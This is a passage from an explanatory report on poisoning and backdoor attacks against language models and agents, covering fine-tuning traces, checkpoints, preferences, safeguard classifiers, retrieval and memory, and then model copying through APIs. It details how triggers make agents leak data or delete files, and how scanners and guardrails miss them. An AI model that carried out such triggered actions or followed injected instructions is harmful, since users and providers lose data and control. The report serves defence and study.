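If a backdoor needs only a fixed number of documents, a filter has to catch nearly all the poison to be useful. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the raw data and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. A filter can search for random characters or fake conversation labels, but poison can also be ordinary prose, and the most effective documents in the agent study looked like routine technical writing.

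Providers could instead treat text according to where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Dropping all comments would prevent this attack entirely, but it would also remove much useful discussion and would not stop attackers who publish their own pages.

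Records of origin work best when data can be compared with a trusted original. Carlini and colleagues proposed that image datasets include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six datasets adopted the idea. Anyone who checks the hashes is safe from the expired-domain attack, but also discards many harmless pictures that website owners have resized or compressed. In one dataset, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes.

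Copying Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a malicious edit. Holding each snapshot back for a day, so that trusted editors could correct it, would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. Neither approach works for the web as a whole, because most web pages have no trusted original and no group of editors checking them.

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how often planted text survives this rewriting. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger for a jailbreak in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents to keep their planted text would need to start with about 21,000 if the text was random characters, but only about 380 if it was a plain false claim. Rewriting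 is therefore a strong defence against artificial triggers but a weak one against propaganda. It protects the model only if the provider leaves the original pages out of the training data.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A provider can also examine the model after training. Most methods for doing this require access to the weights, which customers of an AI service don't have.

Some scanners try to recover the trigger itself. One described in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ranked the true trigger first on a publicly released model with a backdoor. Another, called Trigger in the Haystack, has the model generate text freely, since it may reproduce poisoned data it memorised, including the trigger.

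Such scanners work poorly when there is no fixed phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of free generation on a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to it. The scanner in *Localize-and-Detect* flagged none of 18 models poisoned without an explicit trigger, although the text it drew from each of them contained pieces of the planted material. A planted preference for a brand would be just as hard to find this way.

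In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks that worked on the model but were unrelated to the backdoor.

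A simpler method, trying candidate triggers one at a time, worked in every case where the backdoor worked. But the researchers had put the real trigger into the list of about 24,000 candidates. Testing each candidate on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million replies. Trying every pair of candidates would mean testing 576 million combinations, so the method is unlikely to find an unknown phrase.

A defender may be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, computed from the weights alone, that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The statistic failed when the attacker trained the model specifically to defeat it, but someone who only plants web pages could not do that, because it requires changing the training procedure. However, these backdoors came from fine-tuning,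 as did those in *ToxScreen*, and a backdoor learned among hundreds of billions of pretraining tokens may leave fainter traces in the weights.

Since no one can be certain that the data is clean or that a scan has caught every backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. Restricting an agent's permissions would limit the harm from a backdoor, whatever its trigger, just as it limits the harm from prompt injection.

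### Larger models

The models in the pretraining experiments were all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, of which about 420,000, or one in 620,000, were poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, which is about 40 times as much training data. If 420,000 poisoned tokens were still enough, they would be one in 26 million. The experiments gave no sign that the required number would rise with more data, but the amounts of training data they tested also differed by only a factor of about 40.

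The evidence on agent backdoors covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate was still rising at the largest size they tested. They also point out that many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains mostly on selected, high-quality text. Their experiments did not include this phase, which could remove the effect of poison from the open web, or strengthen it if some of the poison passes the selection.

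## How can poison enter after pretraining?

Poisoned web pages affect the final model only if a crawler collects them, they pass several filters, and their effect survives all the training that follows. Poison added after pretraining avoids some of these obstacles. A fine-tuning dataset may contain a few thousand examples instead of billions of documents, so 100 poisoned examples make up a noticeable share of it. There is also less later training that could overwrite their effect.

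| Entry point | Who can reach it | Who suffers | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fine-tuning data | Contributors to a public dataset, data sellers, owners of websites where developers collect data | Users of every model trained on it | The weights |
| Published models | Anyone who uploads a model | Whoever runs the model, and their users | The weights |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Any customer, or anyone whose text gets into a customer's dataset | Third parties, or the customer's users | The weights of one customer's copy |
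| Ratings of answers | Users, hired raters, suppliers of rating data | All users of the model | The weights |
| Safeguards that learn from new attacks | Anyone who can write a working jailbreak | Customers whose harmless questions get blocked, or third parties | The weights of a separate classifier |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection | Users who ask about the subject | Only what the model reads |
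| An assistant's memory | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | The user whose memory it is | Only what the model reads |

Researchers call all seven "poisoning", although planting a document or a memory involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Shared fine-tuning data

To turn a language model into an agent, developers often fine-tune it on traces, which record step by step what an agent saw and did. Some developers download traces instead of collecting their own. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of an attacker who contributes poisoned traces to an open dataset that developers trust.

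In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned examples this takes. They trained one agent to handle customer service for a simulated shop and another to use simulated websites. Each poisoned example showed the agent reading a harmless-looking trigger and then sending the user's information to the attacker's server.

The customer-service agent learned from about 4,000 traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 made the attack work 1% of the time, and 100 made it work 97% of the time. The web agent learned from about 45,000 single steps. The attack failed with fewer than 225 poisoned steps and worked 99% of the time with 454. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones, so a developer who checked only performance would have missed the poisoning.

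These counts are close to the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in pretraining. But the number needed depends on the set-up (it was 750 examples in *SilentCall*) and on the trigger. With 5% of the web examples poisoned, a trigger written as ordinary text worked 98% of the time, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length worked 8% of the time.

An attacker can target a whole task instead of using a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned pieces of creative writing that all mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or name. When asked for a poem, the models included the planted item 39% of the time on average. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The item appeared in under 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks.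 The planted items were harmless, but a company could try to plant the name of its product in the same way. Training the model to predict the instructions as well as the answers is a partial defence that takes little extra effort, and it substantially reduced the attack's success.

### Poisoning the place where developers collect data

Developers often have a strong "teacher" model browse websites or use tools, then fine-tune a smaller "student" on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide a prompt injection in a page. If the teacher follows it, the recording of its mistake becomes a training example, so the attacker can poison the dataset without having access to it.

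Boisvert and colleagues tried this with a web-browsing teacher. Other copies of the same model described the goal of each recording and discarded recordings that made little sense. Even so, 1,242 of the 54,000 remaining steps (2.3%) were poisoned. Training raised the rate at which the student followed the hidden instructions from 41% to 92%. For the customer-service agent, the attack's success rate rose from 17% to 100%.

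Some of that increase may have come from the students getting better at carrying out tasks in general. Training raised the web agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from under 1% to 16%. Comparing the poisoned student with one trained on clean recordings would separate this improvement from the effect of the poisoning. Either way, the attack turns a single prompt injection against the teacher into a lasting weakness in the student.

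### Ready-made models

Many developers start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that someone else has published. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between malicious code in the model file, which runs when someone loads it, and a backdoor in the weights. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, and Microsoft offers such scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. But these scanners won't find a backdoor, because the weights are only numbers.

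Further fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took agents trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned and fine-tuned them further on clean examples. The customer-service backdoor still worked over 90% of the time after up to 5,000 clean examples. The web backdoor worked every time, even after training on a clean version of the dataset that had been poisoned.

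Microsoft researchers published several results on this problem in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discussed how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment with Northeastern University, shares three authors with that post. It planted backdoors in open models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The trigger could appear in any file or tool output the agent read, and it made the agent issue a command that deleted the user's files, sent the attacker a copy of every command the user ran, or let the attacker connect to the computer.

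The researchers started with about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks and added poisoned versions of some of them. For every poisoned example, they included a matching one without the trigger, so that the model would learn to react only to the trigger. They then tested the agents on five well-known software projects that were not used in training.

| Poisoned examples, as a share of clean ones | Approximate number | Success on unfamiliar projects |
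|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 240 | 0% |
| 25% | 600 | 33–63% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 84–95% |

On tasks like those in the training data, the attack already worked at least 86% of the time with 25% poisoning. This may explain much of the difference from the attack on the customer-service agent, which needed only 2.5%, because that agent's test tasks were new but used the same simulated shop and tools as its training. Someone who slips examples into a public dataset is unlikely to reach 25%, but someone who publishes a checkpoint controls all the training and can use as much poison as they like.

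The backdoor also depended on the models' written reasoning. In the poisoned examples, the model noted that it had seen the trigger and would now issue the command. When Syros and colleagues left these notes out of the examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to 0% for the larger one. A user who reads the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, though few people read all of it.

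Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, so the researchers tried to repair the damage with a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. On a test of terminal work, the smaller model's score had dropped from 31% to 24%, and the repair raised it to 36%. The larger model's score had dropped from 41% to 36% and stayed near 36% after the repair, although the model did better on tasks it finished in time. Neither backdoor weakened much, and the one in the smaller model still worked 96% of the time.

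An attacker who publishes a checkpoint doesn't know which program will run it. Syros and colleagues built the poisoned examples with Anthropic's Claude Code, where the attack worked 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger one. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source coding program, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

Backdoors like these need little equipment. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* ("The cost of AI poisoning is frighteningly low", 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software-security company Semgrep. She poisoned an open model in about an hour for under $100. That covers only making the model, and an attacker would still have to persuade people to use it.

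*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post from the security company AISLE, describes models trained to repair flawed code. On most projects they did only that, but on Linux code they also inserted a line that printed a harmless message. Linux's file paths and coding style triggered the insertion, so there was no secret word for a scanner to find.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a method called Lazarus that does this through small changes to a finished model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), Lazarus requires editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. Microsoft also found that agents running on leading models can spot such edits because the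 changed weights look abnormal.

### Are larger models safer?

Larger models do not seem to be safer. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the customer-service data for four models from the same family. The attack worked 47% of the time on the model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smallest model may have been too weak to learn the behaviour reliably.

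Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data. Their own tests of 12 models showed no consistent effect of size, but their figures don't rule one out. The two largest models, both from the Qwen-2 family, had the highest average attack success rates. Within that family, the averages were 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. Differences between families are large enough to hide such a trend when all 12 models are compared together.

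These models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The results give providers no reason to rely on size for protection, but they don't show how much poison an attacker would need against a leading model.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A malicious customer can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, but an outsider has to get poison into an honest customer's dataset. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on old help-desk conversations. Any shopper could have written the shopper's side of a conversation, but fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate only the assistant's side. The attacker would therefore have to get the assistant to misbehave in the original conversation, as the hostile website did with the teacher.

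A provider can screen uploads with a guardrail model, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. Boisvert and colleagues tested four public guardrail models, including one from OpenAI, on their poisoned agent data.

| Guardrail model | Web: poison caught | Web: clean data flagged | Customer service: poison caught | Customer service: clean data flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
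| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

The guardrails missed almost all the poisoned data, and OpenAI's model flagged more of the clean data than of the poisoned data. It flagged addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer service. The malicious step was a call that sent data to an outside server, which many legitimate agents also do. A guardrail is more likely to catch a customer who wants to remove a model's refusals, because the uploaded answers are openly harmful.

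Recordings from hostile websites were somewhat easier to screen because they still contained the hidden instructions. AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web steps with no false alarms. That would still leave about 380 of the 1,242, more than the 225 at which the attack began to work. On the customer-service data, the best guardrail caught 21% of the poisoned traces and left 158, though 100 had been enough for the attack to work.

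These tests cover public guardrails, and a provider may run better private filters on its customers' uploads. The provider would still have to judge whether an ordinary-looking action was right for a particular task, which stronger models also did unreliably. Boisvert and colleagues had models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family review agents' actions as they happened. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the websites with no false alarms, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions.

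A provider can also look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. One method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and flags tasks that activate the changes in unusual ways. In the researchers' tests, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. Its baseline for normal behavior came from somewhat different data, and a provider rarely has a perfect sample of what its customers will do.

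### Ratings of the model's answers

In the later part of post-training, developers use preferences, each of which records that a person liked one answer to a question better than another. One common method trains a separate reward model to give answers scores, *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If a reward model scores a refusal 2 points higher than a harmful answer, it predicts that people will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. An attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected answers whenever a question contains a trigger trains the reward model to give harmful answers to those questions higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly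 on the preferences.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested attacks that poison both the example answers and the preferences. The trigger was an ordinary phrase added to a harmful request, and the attack succeeded if the model complied. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 example refusals (2%) made the attack succeed over 90% of the time at first, but training on clean preferences then reduced its success rate to almost zero.

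Poisoning the preferences too brought the behaviour back. The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with DPO.

| Poisoned example refusals | Poisoned preferences | Attack success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so 0.5% plus 1% is not the same number of examples as 1.5% of the preferences. The experiment still shows that about 22 poisoned refusals, which had no effect on their own, can reduce the number of preferences an attacker has to poison.

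The attack was harder with a reward model. Poisoning 5% of the preferences had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the example answers. Doing both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest of the four. A provider that tested each dataset separately would have judged both attacks harmless.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preferences deactivated the backdoor from the example answers without removing it, since poisoned preferences could bring it back. The backdoors in the web and coding agents kept working after clean training. The likely reason for the difference, as in the pretraining experiments, is that the clean preferences directly opposed the planted behaviour by rewarding safe answers to harmful requests, while clean agent tasks rarely teach an agent not to send data to a stranger.

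These attackers could edit a finished dataset of preferences, but an ordinary user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in a chat can rate only the answers the model gives. If the model always refuses, there is no harmful answer to reward, so the attacker may need a jailbreak first. They would also need many accounts, since 1% of a million ratings is 10,000. Biasing the model towards a brand could be easier, because it mentions brands anyway. Some reinforcement learning uses automatic checks instead of ratings, such as running the code a model has written, so this kind of attacker has nothing to rate.

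### Safeguards that learn from new attacks

Providers screen requests with classifiers, which may miss jailbreaks newer than their training data. Some providers use a method called Rapid Response, in which they collect jailbreaks that got through, have a language model write variations of each, and retrain the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) points out that Anthropic uses this method in some of its safeguards, and that the method lets attackers write part of the training data.

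One attack hides a prompt injection inside a working jailbreak. The jailbreak works when the provider checks it, so the provider adds it to its collection of jailbreaks. When the provider's language model tries to write variations of it, the model follows the hidden instructions and writes examples of the attacker's choice, all of which the provider labels as unsafe.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama Guard 4, a public classifier from Meta, using Google's Gemini models to write the variations. The training set had 3,000 harmless requests and 3,000 variations of 900 jailbreaks. Each jailbreak produced about three variations, so an attacker who poisoned 18 jailbreaks could control up to 1% of the training set. The attacker needed far fewer texts than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments.

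An attacker can also use the attack to get harmless requests blocked. When the planted examples were multiple-choice questions, the retrained classifier blocked every multiple-choice question in the test. When the attacker targeted professional law, it blocked 98% of questions on that subject, and when the attacker targeted the name ChatGPT, it blocked 95% of harmless requests that mentioned it. Across five targeted subjects, the average block rate was 78%, compared with 5% for other subjects. A rival could use this to make a service useless for one group of customers while barely changing the provider's overall figures.

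The attack can also let harmful requests through, even though the attacker can add only examples that the provider will label unsafe. The researchers took harmless requests that mentioned Harry Potter, removed the mentions, and planted the edited versions. Harry Potter then appeared only in the safe requests in the training data, and the classifier apparently learned to treat the name as a sign of safety. Harmful requests with the chosen subject added got past the classifier 87% of the time in one test and up to 96% in others. This worked even for types of jailbreak the classifier had just trained on.

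The researchers didn't attack Anthropic's own system, which may check its training data more carefully. A provider could check each variation for harmful content before labelling it, instead of checking only the original jailbreak. That should remove many of the planted examples, since they are harmless requests.

### Documents the model retrieves

With retrieval-augmented generation, the attacker plants a document in the collection the application searches. The application scores every document by how closely it matches the question and adds the few highest-scoring ones to the model's input. The planted document therefore has to score high enough to be selected, and then cause the model to produce the output the attacker wants.

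In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to change the answer to a question with one document. Each document states the accepted answer, describes an invented discovery that overturned it, and claims that several authorities now agree on the attacker's answer. In one example, the document says that older cast lists name Greg Wise as Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, then claims that newly found contracts give the role to Hugh Grant.

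They planted one such document for each of 100 questions from three standard sets and tested four small open models.

| Question set | Genuine passages in the collection | Planted documents | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% |

The first two collections are unrealistically small. Nearly half of the first was false, and its original version has about 2.7 million documents. The attack worked least well in the largest collection, where a planted document had more competition, but the question sets also differ in other ways. The researchers did not test defences.

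NIST counts such attacks as prompt injection, but these documents contain only false claims and no instructions, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss them. The harm is limited to people who ask about the subject, but it can continue after the document is removed if the provider has already trained a model on the answers.

### An assistant's memory

Microsoft defines AI memory poisoning as an outsider inserting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's stored notes, which the assistant then treats as the user's own preferences. The host of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026) said, "This isn't model retraining". MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning as a separate technique.

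The attacker needs the assistant to read a text and save something from it. For example, a web page could tell a shopper's assistant to remember that the shopper trusts a certain kettle brand. One note can be enough, because the assistant's software may add it to every later conversation about kettles. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, the note can keep influencing the assistant after the conversation ends. A later section covers the real cases that Microsoft has counted.

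A poisoned memory normally affects one user, or one team if its members share an assistant. It is much easier to repair than poisoned weights, because the user can delete the note if the assistant shows its memory. But the user has to notice the note first, and one about a favourite kettle brand looks like something they might have said themselves.

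## How is a model copied through its API, and is that an attack?

Model theft, the third technique in Gartner's forecast, does not change the provider's model. Someone can work out every parameter of a very small model from a handful of its answers. Large language models have far too many parameters for that, so copiers train their own model to imitate the answers.

### Three queries for three unknowns

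Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a simple and very common kind of classifier. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the last step by computing the log-odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

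With two features there are three unknowns, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*, and each exact probability gives one linear equation in them. Three queries are therefore enough. Suppose a spam filter considers only the number of links in a message and its length in hundreds of words. The attacker sends three messages:

| Links | Hundreds of words | Spam probability | Log-odds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 11.92% | −2 |
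| 1 | 1 | 73.11% | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.74% | −3 |

Adding a link raises the log-odds by 3, so *w*₁ = 3. Adding 100 words lowers them by 1, so *w*₂ = −1. The first row then gives *b* = −1. The attacker's copy gives the same probability as the original for every message.

Copying a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues copied a set of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. They also copied larger models hosted by Amazon and BigML, though they had trained these themselves through their own accounts. Copying one of the Amazon models took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

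Hiding the confidence scores meant the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

### Why copiers imitate large models

The equations for a neural network are not linear, so solving them may produce only an approximate copy of the model. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a tiny network with 2,225 parameters, or five queries per parameter, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. At the same ratio, copying a language model with 520 billion parameters would take 2.6 trillion queries. The comparison is rough because a language model's reply contains many tokens, though most replies show only which tokens the model chose, which reveals much less than exact probabilities.

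In 2024, a group led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the last layer, but no others, of two small commercial language models from OpenAI for under $20. That layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. API options let users read and adjust token probabilities, which exposed enough of those scores for the group to work out the layer. OpenAI then restricted those options.

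A competitor seldom needs the weights to copy a model. In distillation, the copier has a "teacher" model answer many prompts and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student can have a different size and design. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers and use the grades for reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

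People who copy models especially want the reasoning that many models write before their final answer. The answer to a math problem may be a single number, which gives the student model little to imitate, while the reasoning shows each step. Providers therefore often show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

### What the providers have reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of task and included an instruction to reason in the user's language. Google concluded that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the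 world, but does not name them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

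In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
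| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not every exchange produced an answer for a student model to learn from. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between April and June. The September count for an overlapping period is five times as high. Alibaba may have stepped up its campaign in July, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to it later.

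Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the developers mostly went through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. A daily limit of 1,000 queries per account would have done little to stop it. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors that got them from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A provider that monitors its API for suspicious queries may see nothing unusual in such conversations, because ordinary users wrote the prompts.

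Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. They saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, a common step in getting Claude to reveal its reasoning.

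Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut harvested data by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it measured the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. The drop is therefore in the most valuable material, but a copier can still train on final answers. Anthropic also cannot count extraction that it fails to detect.

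### Support, denials and doubts

The US government supports the accusations. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, which named StepFun and five firms that are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies believe that the six firms also copied models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

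The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the dates are wrong.

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry had already responded to claims that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both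 points can be true, since companies distil their own models, but the ministry was defending a practice while denying that Chinese companies had used it on American models.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports the ministry's argument that American companies have distilled many Chinese models. The ministry was talking about models that Chinese developers publish for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic accuses the developers of breaking its terms of service and using fraudulent accounts.

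The companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later.

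Sources disagree about how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact, because a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse and using them well is a research problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, thought it almost impossible to train a model as strong as Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable 5 so quickly. Anthropic had published Fable 5's system card only in June. But the agencies list Fable 5 as a significant source of Kimi K3's training data.

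Anthropic's figures are the most detailed available, but Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and lobbies for restrictions on selling them chips. It attributes the campaigns using evidence such as internet addresses, account details and request data that matched staff members' public profiles, most of which outsiders cannot check. Beijing's denials are much less specific and don't address the individual campaigns.

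### Theft, competition or cyberattack?

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. The business argument against copying is older than language models. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a provider may recover the cost of training through query fees, and loses that income if a customer can copy the model for less. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

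The opposing argument is that the providers did something similar. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's accusations won little public sympathy because the company had trained its own models on huge amounts of copyrighted material from the internet. It is fair to call a provider inconsistent if it did this and then objects to others learning from its output without permission, but that doesn't excuse paying for access with a stolen card.

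Providers do not always share official definitions of an attack. NIST counts model extraction as a privacy attack because it is concerned with the provider's secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group focuses on the service users receive, and writes that extraction does not typically put average users at risk because it does not threaten the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services".

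Some ordinary users were harmed in the cases Anthropic describes. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, exposed internal code and working passwords this way. The resellers also harmed the people whose cards and API keys they had stolen.

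These harms came from how the developers got access and how they treated their own customers, and a company could copy a model without causing any of them. If it pays for an account in its own name and trains on the answers, it may break its contract and take business from the provider, but the service still works correctly for everyone else and no one's data leaks. Calling this a cyberattack uses the word loosely. The word fits fraud on the scale Anthropic describes much better.

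Defenses against distillation can also harm honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The provider would then poison a competitor's training data, and a customer it suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

### A copy to practise on

An attacker can also use a copy as a surrogate for preparing attacks on the original. With the spam filter's weights, the attacker knows that a message with one link has log-odds of 2 minus its length in hundreds of words, and so can work out without further queries that the filter will accept any such message longer than 200 words. Tramèr and colleagues call this use of a copy a "stepping stone to evasion".

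Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries a privacy attack needs. An earlier attack reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data, but would have needed about 800,000 queries to do this for all 40 people in it. Tramèr and colleagues made an approximate copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then used it to reconstruct the faces on their own computer, and the results looked the same.

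A distilled language model is a less certain guide to which attacks will work on its teacher. *ThinkTrap* suggests that the two may share some weaknesses, because its prompts transferred better between models trained on the same DeepSeek answers. But if the copy lacks the teacher's refusals, almost any jailbreak will work on it, and the attacker will learn little about which ones work on the teacher. Google and Anthropic describe copiers who wanted the models' abilities rather than a copy to test attacks on.

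### What distillation does to the totals

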